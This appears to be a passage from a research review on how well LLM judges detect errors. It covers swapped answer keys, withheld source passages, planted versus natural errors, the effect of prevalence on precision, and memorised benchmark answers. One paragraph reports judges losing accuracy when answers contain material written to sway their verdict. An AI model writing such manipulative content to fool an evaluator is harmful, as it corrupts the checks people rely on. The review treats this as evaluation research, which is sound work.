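Lee and colleagues studied the opposite problem by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the original reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell. They also wrote a candidate answer to match each reference. The judge was supposed to grade the candidate against whichever reference it was given, so with the swapped reference it should pass Bing Russell and flag Shere Khan.

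They did this for about 3,450 questions from four datasets, with 13 judges. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as another person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The judges were almost always more than 90% accurate with the original references. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some judges lost after the swap on general-knowledge questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ).

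| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

A judge that ignored the swapped references and always relied on correct knowledge would score zero, because it would pass Shere Khan and flag Bing Russell. Llama 3.3 scored 36.2% on SciQ after random swaps, so it must have contradicted the reference more often than it followed it. GPT-4o's errors were mostly false alarms. On the same questions, it rejected 86% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference.

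The losses seem to occur because the reference contradicts the judges' beliefs. They were larger when the researchers swapped in a famous person than when they swapped in an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The loss almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. The judges evidently understood the task and could do it when the reference didn't contradict a strong belief.

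Lee and colleagues tried four remedies on GPT-4o. On SciQ with random swaps, telling it to rely only on the reference cut its loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, while worked examples made almost no difference. Asking it to reason before answering raised the loss to 66.2 points, and a majority vote over several such attempts left it at 65.4. Reasoning did reduce the losses from plausible swaps, to about 2 points on two of the datasets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

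They conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of judges that use references. That seems too strong, since GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset they tested. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did far better than the ordinary version. However, a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, still lost 40 points on SciQ after random swaps. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the problem may be minor for the best current judges. But many people use small or older models as judges because they are cheap.

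### Would a real answer key say that?

One objection is that no real answer key would name Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. A person who saw that key would assume it was a mistake, so a judge that rejects the answer could be acting sensibly. Lee and colleagues reply that they needed artificial conflicts to control the experiment, and that a judge told to grade against a reference should do so even when the reference conflicts with the answer it would give.

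This is a good reply if the aim is to measure whether judges follow the reference. Real conflicts happen because facts change after a model's training and accepted answers vary between regions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example, testing 13 judges on whether users' requests were safe under a stated policy. A country or company may have good reasons to treat requests about alcohol as unsafe, so a judge's usual standard isn't more correct than the policy. The judges mostly applied their usual standard even when the policy differed. But giving them explanations of slang that was probably too recent for their training data raised their F1 scores by 0.06 on average.

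The reply is much weaker as evidence about correct references, where the realistic worry is that a judge with a mistaken belief will overrule a key that is right. Lee and colleagues' test with the judges' own answers is relevant because it used only questions on which the judge had disagreed with the original key. The judges graded about as accurately when the reference was the key as when it was their own answer, so they showed little sign of favouring their own beliefs over the key. Some of those disagreements were slight, such as "secularism" where the key had "separationism", but Krumdick and colleagues also found that human-written references helped judges most on questions the judges had got wrong.

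Krumdick and colleagues also found that false references led judges to reject correct answers, which seems to conflict with judges overruling false references here. The results may differ because a judge can be much more confident about Shere Khan than about a long calculation in finance.

### When the score with a reference is an upper bound

Researchers often assume that a judge's score with the reference is the most it could achieve without it. A simple model shows when this is true. Let B be the judge's balanced accuracy without the reference, and suppose it follows the reference on a share t of the items and otherwise judges as it would have without it. Let u be the share of correct candidates that it flags when it follows the reference, and v the share of flawed candidates that it passes. If it is equally likely to follow the reference on every item, then

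balanced accuracy with the reference = t × (1 − (u + v)/2) + (1 − t) × B

The reference raises the score only if

u + v < 2 × (1 − B)

The right-hand side is the share of correct candidates that the judge flags without the reference plus the share of errors it misses. So the reference helps if following it causes fewer mistakes than it prevents, with both error rates counted equally.

For a question with one right answer, u and v should be close to zero. On HaluEval, they would add up to about 0.16 if the judge always followed the reference, far below the judge's 0.71 without it. On FRANK, the sum is about 0.90 with the reference summary alone and 0.46 for the judge with the article, so adding the reference should do harm. With both texts, a t of 0.7 predicts a balanced accuracy of 0.617 and a false-positive rate of 69%, very close to the measured 0.618 and 70%. The size of the drop is therefore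 plausible if the judge mostly followed the reference, though this agreement doesn't prove that it switched between the two texts in this way.

Disbelief affects only t. A judge that overrules a correct and unique reference loses some of the improvement but still scores at least as well as it would have without the reference. Too much trust does harm when u is large, so the main danger is acceptable answers that differ from the reference.

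A judge's balanced accuracy with the reference is therefore an upper bound on its balanced accuracy without it if the reference is correct, the judge can recognise that every correct candidate agrees with it, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Arithmetic problems with a checked answer key come close to meeting these conditions. The bound can fail for summaries and stories, for answer keys that contain mistakes, and for proofs when a weak judge gives credit for any resemblance to the reference solution.

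The bound can appear to hold for recall even when it fails for balanced accuracy. On FRANK, the judge found 93% of errors when given the article and the reference, and 84% when given only the article, so a team that looked only at recall would think the reference had helped. The judge's balanced accuracy with the reference was 0.618, and a team that saw only that score might reject the judge, even though it would reach 0.769 in ordinary use, with just the article.

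## Can an evaluation hide more than deployment does?

An evaluation can hide more than deployment does, most easily when researchers withhold source material along with the correct answer. Nobody has the correct answer to a new question, but the system that answered it had the user's request, its own instructions, retrieved passages, tool results or other material to work from. A well-built judge can read this material too, so researchers who hide it in a test will understate the judge's ability. They will overstate it if they supply material the judge won't have in deployment.

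How much a test should hide therefore depends on the deployment. If a company's judge never receives the system's instructions, the test should leave them out too, and a low score is then accurate.

### An error that nobody could see in the answer

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. Annotators marked the errors in these responses word by word. One user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to work out the cost. But one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source.

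Kumar and colleagues showed this reply to a judge three times without the passages, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the reply and pointed to the price range.

A more capable judge would have had the same difficulty. Suppose the system had given the same reply to the same question after retrieving three passages that contained no prices. The reply would then be correct. A judge that sees only the question and the reply gets identical input in both cases, so it flags both with the same probability, q. Its recall on the flawed reply is q, its false-positive rate on the correct one is also q, and

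balanced accuracy = (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5

whatever the value of q. Knowing what builders charge wouldn't help either, because the reply makes a claim about the passages and not about building costs.

Real test sets aren't made up of such exact pairs. Without the source, a judge can still use background knowledge to catch a false claim, or detect that an answer contradicts itself, so only an experiment can show how much worse it performs.

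### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran this experiment with three judges. The cheapest was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much. One of their test sets was LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* (2024) assembled from earlier datasets to test whether documents support the claims that models make. They drew 1,100 claims from its 11 parts. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

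On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the faulty text, and the researchers scored how much the quotes overlapped with the text people had marked. The sample had 250 answers with errors and 50 without.

| Judge | LLM-AggreFact balanced accuracy, no document | RAGTruth F1, no passages | RAGTruth F1, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.575 | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
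| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.587 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The cheapest judge with the passages beat the most expensive one without them. Hiding the passages also shrank Opus's lead over Gemini from 0.14 to 0.02, so a team that tested without passages might conclude that the better judge wasn't worth its price. This second effect didn't occur on LLM-AggreFact, where the judges scored close together in both conditions.

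The task itself partly explains the low scores without a document. LLM-AggreFact's labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, so a judge that can't read the document has to guess. The experiment showed that none of the three judges guessed much better than chance, and that paying more barely helped.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions didn't make up for the missing source either. When Kumar and colleagues added such a check to the judge that wasn't shown the passages, its recall on 400 flawed RAGTruth answers fell from 65% to 30%, and false alarms fell too. Most of the errors contradicted the passages but left the answer consistent with itself.

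The source doesn't always help this much. On HaluEval, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. For translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could see the English sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English led the judge to focus on meaning rather than other faults.

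How much the source passages improve recall also depends on how complaints are matched to marked errors. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, the passages raised recall from 65% to 91% when a small language model did the matching. A stricter method, which checked only whether the quoted text overlapped a marked error, gave 95% without the passages and 92% with them. A judge can score well under this second method by quoting nearly everything, because it doesn't have to say what is wrong. The LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 scores in the table are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the small model.

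### The wrong document, and a tenth of the right one

A judge might do better with a document just because the prompt looks more complete. To test this, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini length-matched passages from a different question. The small model did the matching here, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures.

| Shown with the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
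|---|---|---|
| No passages | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's passages | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right passages | 92% | 7.5 |

With the wrong passages, the judge flagged more of everything, and some of the extra flags happened to match real errors. The higher recall is therefore as misleading as it was with the reference summaries. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right passages did much less damage, lowering recall from 92% to 87%.

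Judges don't always react to irrelevant material this way. Alloula and colleagues found that it barely changed most judges' scores for the safety of requests and replies, perhaps because a safety verdict doesn't depend on finding support for each statement. The available verdicts may matter too. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), judges checking 300 claims could answer "not enough information". When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, a 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21.

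Most of those verdicts were correct, so the judges may have relied on prior knowledge or on something useful in the other passages. But the same study also used a more elaborate procedure in which the smaller model played every role. In one case, the model labeled the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals "refuted" because an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365.

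The judge may not need all of the right source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Recall fell from 92.7% with the full source to 90.8%, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

They say a tenth of the source provides almost all of its benefit, but the recall figures only weakly support that, because the judge still reached 87% recall with the other 89% of the source. The false alarms are stronger evidence, since they nearly tripled when the judge saw only that remainder. A test could therefore use a shortened source and stay fairly close to deployment, provided the shortening keeps the right sentences.

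### When a system acts on the judge's complaints

In the examples so far, a missing source has only lowered a score, but false alarms can also spoil correct work if a system revises its work whenever the judge complains. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or required keywords. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. A judge commented on each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program checked the result.

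| What the writing model received | Constraints met afterwards | Constraints newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% | 56 |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the task | 88% | 64 |
| A true list of the failed constraints | 90% | 13 |

Before revision, the responses met 84% of the constraints. The writing model could see the task throughout, and it fixed 98 constraints when told only to revise. When given complaints from the judge that couldn't see the task, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. In a three-round version with 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

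Hardly anyone would deploy a judge that can't see the task, so this condition is too harsh to represent ordinary use. A more realistic failure is a judge that sees the user's request but not the rules in the system's instructions. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by rewriting each request without its constraints and showing the judge that version. On the same 300 responses, acting on the judge's complaints lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points, while an instruction to revise raised it by 5.9. The result was stable across two repeats, with losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points, though the researchers added this condition after their planned runs and used a language model to rewrite the requests.

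The comparison with plain revision came out differently on other tasks. When the judge saw a factual question but not the supporting passage, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. It fell by 3.0 when the model was only told to revise, so the complaints did no clear extra harm. On arithmetic, plain revision was the worst option, lowering accuracy from 88% to 69%, much as unguided self-correction had hurt older models. Complaints from an uninformed judge were clearly worse than no complaints only on instruction following. On that task, a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also did harm when it couldn't see the task and helped when it could.

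These experiments need independent replication. All three authors work at one company, Hosho. They used three commercial judges, and only Gemini in most of the experiments. They recorded 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments, but in a private repository that outsiders couldn't check. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their preset thresholds and 50 went in the predicted direction. They report that most of their theory's numerical predictions failed. The broad contrast between judges with and without the source was among the predictions that held, and it doesn't depend on the theory being right.

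### Evidence that is easier to find than it would be in use

The opposite mistake is to give the judge better evidence than it will have in deployment, where a search has to find the relevant passages first. Test builders often have the exact passages annotators used to decide on a label, and it's convenient to put those in the prompt.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured the difference with a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. As in error detection, the system had to compare a statement with evidence, though the statements were claims from Wikipedia-based datasets and real fact-checks rather than answers written by a model. They first let the system search a small store of passages chosen from the annotations, then the full collection, and kept the claims, the model and the limit on how much it could read the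 same.

| Claims | Accuracy, annotators' evidence | Accuracy, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 (Wikipedia, written to be difficult) | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC (real fact-checks) | 65.0% | 36.0% |

On the Wikipedia claims, very little of the loss came from the search missing evidence. Where evidence existed, the system was correct on 56 of 66 FEVER claims, down from 57. Most of the loss came from claims whose right verdict was "not enough information", where its correct verdicts fell from 24 of 34 to 6. The small stores often held nothing on the subject of these claims, so it was easy to see that evidence was lacking. The full Wikipedia had pages on the subject, and the system wrongly took them as supporting or refuting the claims.

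The AVeriTeC drop is harder to interpret because the evidence changed. The small stores held the annotators' short answers, while the full collections held archived web pages and often lacked some of the pages the annotators had cited. All three drops are large compared with the differences of a few points between repeated runs. A test that hides the correct verdict can therefore still overstate performance if the evidence has been tidied up.

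### A record with gaps

Some source material is incomplete in ways that neither the judge nor the people running it can see. Shah, Kakade and Patel studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) using internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. Each flawed answer in their test cited a document that had been replaced by the date in question. They gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements.

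With a correct record, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of 48 flawed answers, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the links, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Both texts, no record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
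|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record, although the two documents were in the prompt in both cases. The judges passed most of the missed answers without any comment. The third column is a particular problem for test builders, because "no replacement recorded" was true and the judges still missed most of the errors.

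A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 judged 48 correct answers that cited a document a newer one had updated but not replaced. It raised no false alarms about replacement with the damaged record and 8 when the warning was added, the same number as with no record. With the warning, GPT-5.5 seems to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

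Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, so this isn't purely a failure of the judges. A test with a complete record would not have revealed the problem. Shah and colleagues tested only one collection, in which most replacements had nearly the same title as the original. They deleted links at random, whereas real records tend to miss particular kinds of change. A second random deletion, which shared half its links with the first, gave the same drop for all four judges.

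### An inventory for one deployed judge

Before deciding what to hide, a team can list what the judge will receive in use. Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers homeowners' questions about building work, and a judge checks each reply before the user sees it. For the question about the second floor, the inventory might look like this:

| Information | Will the deployed judge have it? | What the test should do |
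|---|---|---|
| The user's question and the assistant's reply | Yes | Supply both |
| The three passages the assistant retrieved | Yes, if the developers pass them on | Supply those three, including any irrelevant ones |
| The assistant's instructions, such as "quote prices per square foot" | Only if the judge's prompt includes them | Copy the deployed prompt |
| Tool results, such as a floor area from a calculator | Only if the developers pass them on | Supply them in the same form, or leave them out |
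| A better price guide that the search missed | No | Hide it, even if the annotators used it |
| A record of which price guides are out of date | Yes, with gaps | Supply it with realistic gaps |
| The correct cost, or a model reply by an expert | No | Hide it and use it only for scoring |
| The annotators' verdict and the location of the error | No | Hide both |

Product documentation supports the main division in this table. LangChain, which makes tools for building and monitoring language model systems, describes a production run as a record of inputs, outputs and intermediate steps, without a reference output. AI Evals FAQ's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* notes that teams "usually lack reference outputs" for live traffic. Amazon's cloud business offers a check that does need something to compare with. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to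 filter hallucinations in responses* lists the check's inputs as the user's query and a "reference source", which is source material rather than a reference answer.

The rows marked "only if" need the most care, since a system can log its instructions and tool results without showing them to the judge. Kumar and colleagues note that standard judge prompts have no place for either. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an ordinary judge as one that works from a fixed context, so it can't look for them itself. If a judge can search or run tools, the inventory also has to list what the judge can reach, and the test should give it the same access.

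The row about the better price guide also affects the labels. If none of the three passages had mentioned prices, the reply "the cost cannot be determined from these passages" would be faithful to them but of little use to the homeowner. Annotators who had read the better guide might mark the reply as flawed, and a judge given only the three passages would then lose points for an error it couldn't detect. The team has to decide whether the judge should check the reply against the passages or check whether the homeowner got a good answer. If the judge should check for a good answer, its misses on such replies are real failures of the whole system, and the remedy may be a better search instead of a better judge.

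## What still separates the test from deployment once the answer is hidden?

A test can give a judge the same information it will have in use and still produce a misleading score. Most tests contain far more errors than ordinary work does, and researchers often plant those errors or pick them for their difficulty. The questions have settled answers, which the judge may have memorised, and the people who label the candidate answers make mistakes. Some of these differences raise the score and others lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

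### Errors are rarer in ordinary work

Kamoi and colleagues wanted ReaLMistake to contain mistakes that models really make, so they devised three tasks that GPT-4 often failed. In one, a model had to write and solve a maths problem that met several requirements. In another, it had to check every detail of a claim against supplied evidence. In the third, it had to answer a factual question unless the question contained a mistake. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2 70B's contained an error. One expert labelled each response and another checked the label.

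The table gives the share of errors that two leading judges of early 2024 found. Human experts marked a sample of the same responses.

| Task | GPT-4's errors, found by GPT-4 | GPT-4's errors, found by Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4's errors, found by experts | Llama's errors, found by GPT-4 | Llama's errors, found by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 59.5% | 35.9% | 81.8% | 86.9% | 72.7% |
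| Checking claims | 11.9% | 38.6% | 95.5% | 54.8% | 32.6% |
| Spotting faulty questions | 12.6% | 26.4% | 86.4% | 62.1% | 13.3% |

When GPT-4 did flag a GPT-4 response, it was right about nine times in ten. But that precision depended heavily on how common errors were. If π is the prevalence,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Take a judge with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, which is roughly how GPT-4 did on its own maths problems. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag:

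| Prevalence | Real errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | 20 | 0.96 |
| 62% | 372 | 38 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 0.06 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but at 5% prevalence three out of four of its alarms are false. High prevalence in a test therefore inflates precision and F1, but not balanced accuracy.

To reach a precision of 0.9 at 5% prevalence, this judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.35%, or one false alarm per 285 correct answers. ReaLMistake contains only about 250 correct answers. Even if a judge flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could easily be 1%, so a test this small can't show that a judge is good enough for work where errors are rare.

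Newer judges score far higher on other tests, but the same arithmetic applies to them. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) had 12 models check calculations from medical physics, such as how much radiation a treatment machine should deliver. Half of the calculations contained a planted error. The judge saw the inputs and either a colleague's full worksheet or only the final result. In both formats, five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations.

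Nusrat then worked out what these rates would mean if only 1% of calculations were wrong. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the result, it caught 99% of the errors and flagged 4% of the correct results, so about one in five of its alarms would be real. For the seven weaker models, at most one in eleven would be real. Some of the best judges raised no false alarms, but each had checked at most 150 correct results, so Nusrat couldn't rule out that most of their alarms would be false too.

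### Planted errors

Researchers plant errors because measuring recall, the share of errors a detector finds, requires knowing where all the errors are. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) explains that nobody can measure recall directly on data collected from scientific papers, because nobody has labelled which values are wrong.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers, measuring precision with real mistakes and recall with inserted ones. People examined 316 alleged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The checker found 60% of the 90 inserted mistakes. Its precision is high partly because the papers contained so many mistakes, with more than four confirmed per paper. The recall figure covers only inserted mistakes, and the checker may find a larger or smaller share of real ones.

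Planted errors are often too easy to find. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, changed single figures in the accounts of 43 large companies by a fixed percentage, which can leave a figure with more digits than the rounded ones around it. One model caught all 62 errors and flagged none of the clean accounts. When Panda rounded the figures, as real accounts do, the same model caught 79% of the errors. It had probably been relying on the extra digits, which a real accounting mistake would seldom leave.

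Planted errors can also be unusually large. In Nusrat's test, 85% of them moved the result by at least 5%, and more than half moved it by over 20%. A check that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range caught 37% of the errors, with 5% false alarms.

A test's mix of planted errors may also include few of the mistakes that models make most often. Nusrat's calculations include a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient, and leaving it out raises the machine setting by 3.0% to 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out in 19 of its own 20 calculations, but the main test planted this mistake in only one case. When Nusrat planted it in 20 new cases, the three best models tested caught it in every worksheet, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the result, although it had applied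 the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. A hospital that used Sonnet to write such calculations and a weaker model to check them would miss far more errors than the main test suggests.

Planted errors can look natural and still be less varied than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the AI's mistakes as more plausible than real ones. But about two thirds of the AI's mistakes were faulty conditions or boundary errors, while the students' mistakes were messier and more varied. A judge could do well on the imitations and still miss many kinds of mistake that students make.

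Researchers can check whether their planted errors behave like real ones, at least where they have some real ones to compare with. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) used a language model to generate realistic errors in tables, and three detection programs scored about the same on these as on real errors. So Kamoi and colleagues go too far when they argue that artificial mistakes can't be used to evaluate error detection in realistic settings. But errors in a table, such as a misspelt city, are probably easier to imitate than errors in reasoning.

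### Whose mistakes the judge has to find

Some models' mistakes are easier to spot than others', so a test can differ from deployment even if it uses natural errors. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, the same detector found 70.1% of the wrong steps by a small model but only 37.8% of those by a larger one. A test built from an old or weak model's mistakes will therefore tend to overstate how well a judge can check a newer model.

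In ReaLMistake, GPT-4 found far more of the errors in Llama's responses than in GPT-4's, which seems to fit the same pattern. But Claude 3 Opus found fewer of the errors in Llama's responses than in GPT-4's on two of the three tasks. GPT-4 may therefore have missed some errors in GPT-4's responses because an earlier version wrote them and both versions had the same weaknesses.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected natural errors from 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians labelled each of the 1,860 steps. One specialised judge scored 37.3 out of 100 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on an older benchmark, ProcessBench. Both benchmarks use natural errors, so the drop must have other causes, such as harder problems, stronger writers and stricter marking. The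 weaker judges failed mainly because they accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions.

Researchers sometimes make a test harder by keeping only the mistakes that some model has missed. For the programming part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues chose 325 faulty programs because an early GPT-4 had failed to notice the bugs. Choosing items this way understates the ability of that model, and of any other model that tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes, by an amount nobody can work out from the score. It can also distort comparisons by putting the model used to select the items at a disadvantage against other models.

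### One score for many kinds of error

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) break a judge's accuracy down by the type of error and by how the answers are presented. Their main test has 2,092 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one flawed, and the judge must pick the better one. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers by inventing a fact, reversing a piece of logic, claiming too much, or leaving out an important qualification. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most error types.

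To separate the judges, Li and colleagues first kept the 245 pairs that at least one of them had got wrong. Because this selection depended on the judges themselves, they also had Gemini 2.5 Pro construct 139 harder pairs without reference to anyone's mistakes. These are results for four of the judges on the second set, where guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | All pairs | Invented facts | Missing qualifications |
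|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

No judge was reliably good at noticing a missing qualification, including the one that was best overall. Li and colleagues emphasise that the two judges most sensitive to omissions, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, were among the three weakest overall. But with only 30 omission pairs, neither Llama's 56.7% nor GPT-4o-mini's 51.7% is distinguishable from guessing. If most errors in deployment are omissions, an average dominated by invented facts will badly overstate how many errors a judge finds.

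*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar weakness when judges read chains of reasoning. In five attempts per item, the judges caught every contradiction all five times, but caught only 42% of the omissions at least once. An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so the judge has to know what should be there.

How a hard set is selected can also change which model scores higher. On the pairs that judges had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 11.3 points on omissions, but Sonnet was slightly ahead on the independent set.

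Li and colleagues also had a Claude model write some of the flawed answers. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on these than on GPT-4o's, even when the errors were rated equally subtle. However, the ranking of the judges stayed much the same on most types of error. Planted errors therefore seem better for comparing judges than for predicting what share of errors a judge will catch.

In deployment, the judge may also see answers written to sway it. Li and colleagues compared models' scores on JudgeBench, an existing test, with their scores on a version that adds material meant to bias the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10.9 points on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 47.0. An ordinary test would give little indication of which model to trust with such answers.

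### Questions that somebody has settled

Researchers need questions with known answers, which limits what they can test. Kamoi and colleagues kept to high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, avoiding tasks that need expert knowledge or very long documents because their annotators would have struggled with them. Scores on such tests probably overstate how well models detect errors in the harder work left out.

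For routine work, a test can instead understate how well a judge will do. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs written by models. The researchers aimed for problems that the models would solve about half the time. The models solved about 65% of the problems from national competitions, so the researchers added more problems from international ones. A judge that struggles with these proofs may do well on the easier ones that people mostly ask for.

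The correct items are also tidier than they would be in use, because the test needs settled answers. Panda discarded companies whose published data was inconsistent and filled in some missing totals so that they matched exactly. This makes the labels trustworthy, but real accounts have restatements and odd classifications that could set off false alarms. Even without these complications, nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the error-free accounts when the prompt included a checklist of relationships to verify.

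The test leaves out some errors that occur in deployment. Nusrat's judges receive the inputs as given, and no worksheet contains a wrongly copied depth or field size. Real radiotherapy accidents have included mistakes in the data people entered into planning systems, but a high score on this test doesn't show whether a judge would catch such mistakes.

### Answers the judge may remember

Even when the prompt leaves out the answer, the judge may have memorized it during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions enter training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases.

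In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found 47% of the sampled questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 45% of those from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Li and colleagues built their pairs partly from these two benchmarks.

Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the questions that a search found online and 75% on the rest. The models could have memorised the online questions, or those questions could be easier. On TruthfulQA, the models did slightly worse on the online questions (76% against 78%). The search also missed many questions that people could find by hand, so some of the rest were online as well.

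A simple formula shows how much memory could matter to a judge. Let B be its balanced accuracy on unfamiliar questions, R its balanced accuracy with the reference in the prompt, and k the share of questions whose answers it remembers. If remembering an answer helps as much as reading it, then

measured score = B + k × (R − B)

If B is 0.75, R is 0.95 and k is 0.4, a judge that will score 0.75 on new questions would score 0.83 on the test. The bias can't exceed R − B, so memory can seriously inflate the score on short-answer questions, where a reference helps most, but only slightly where a reference makes little difference.

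Dekoninck and colleagues tested this bound for proofs. Eight judges decided whether each of 292 proofs was correct, first without the official solution and then with it. Their accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without the solution and 89.0% with it. Since giving the judges the solution made so little difference, any effect from their having partly memorized it was probably even smaller.

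This is the best available evidence that memory does little harm in proof judging, but it covers only verdicts of correct or incorrect. Reference solutions made more difference in ProofBench, where judges had to give partial credit. A judge might also remember something more useful than the official solution, such as a forum discussion of common wrong approaches.

The filings that Panda altered are public, so a judge might detect a changed revenue figure because the original was in its training data, without checking whether the accounts add up. This wouldn't work on accounts published after the judge was trained.

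### What the labellers saw

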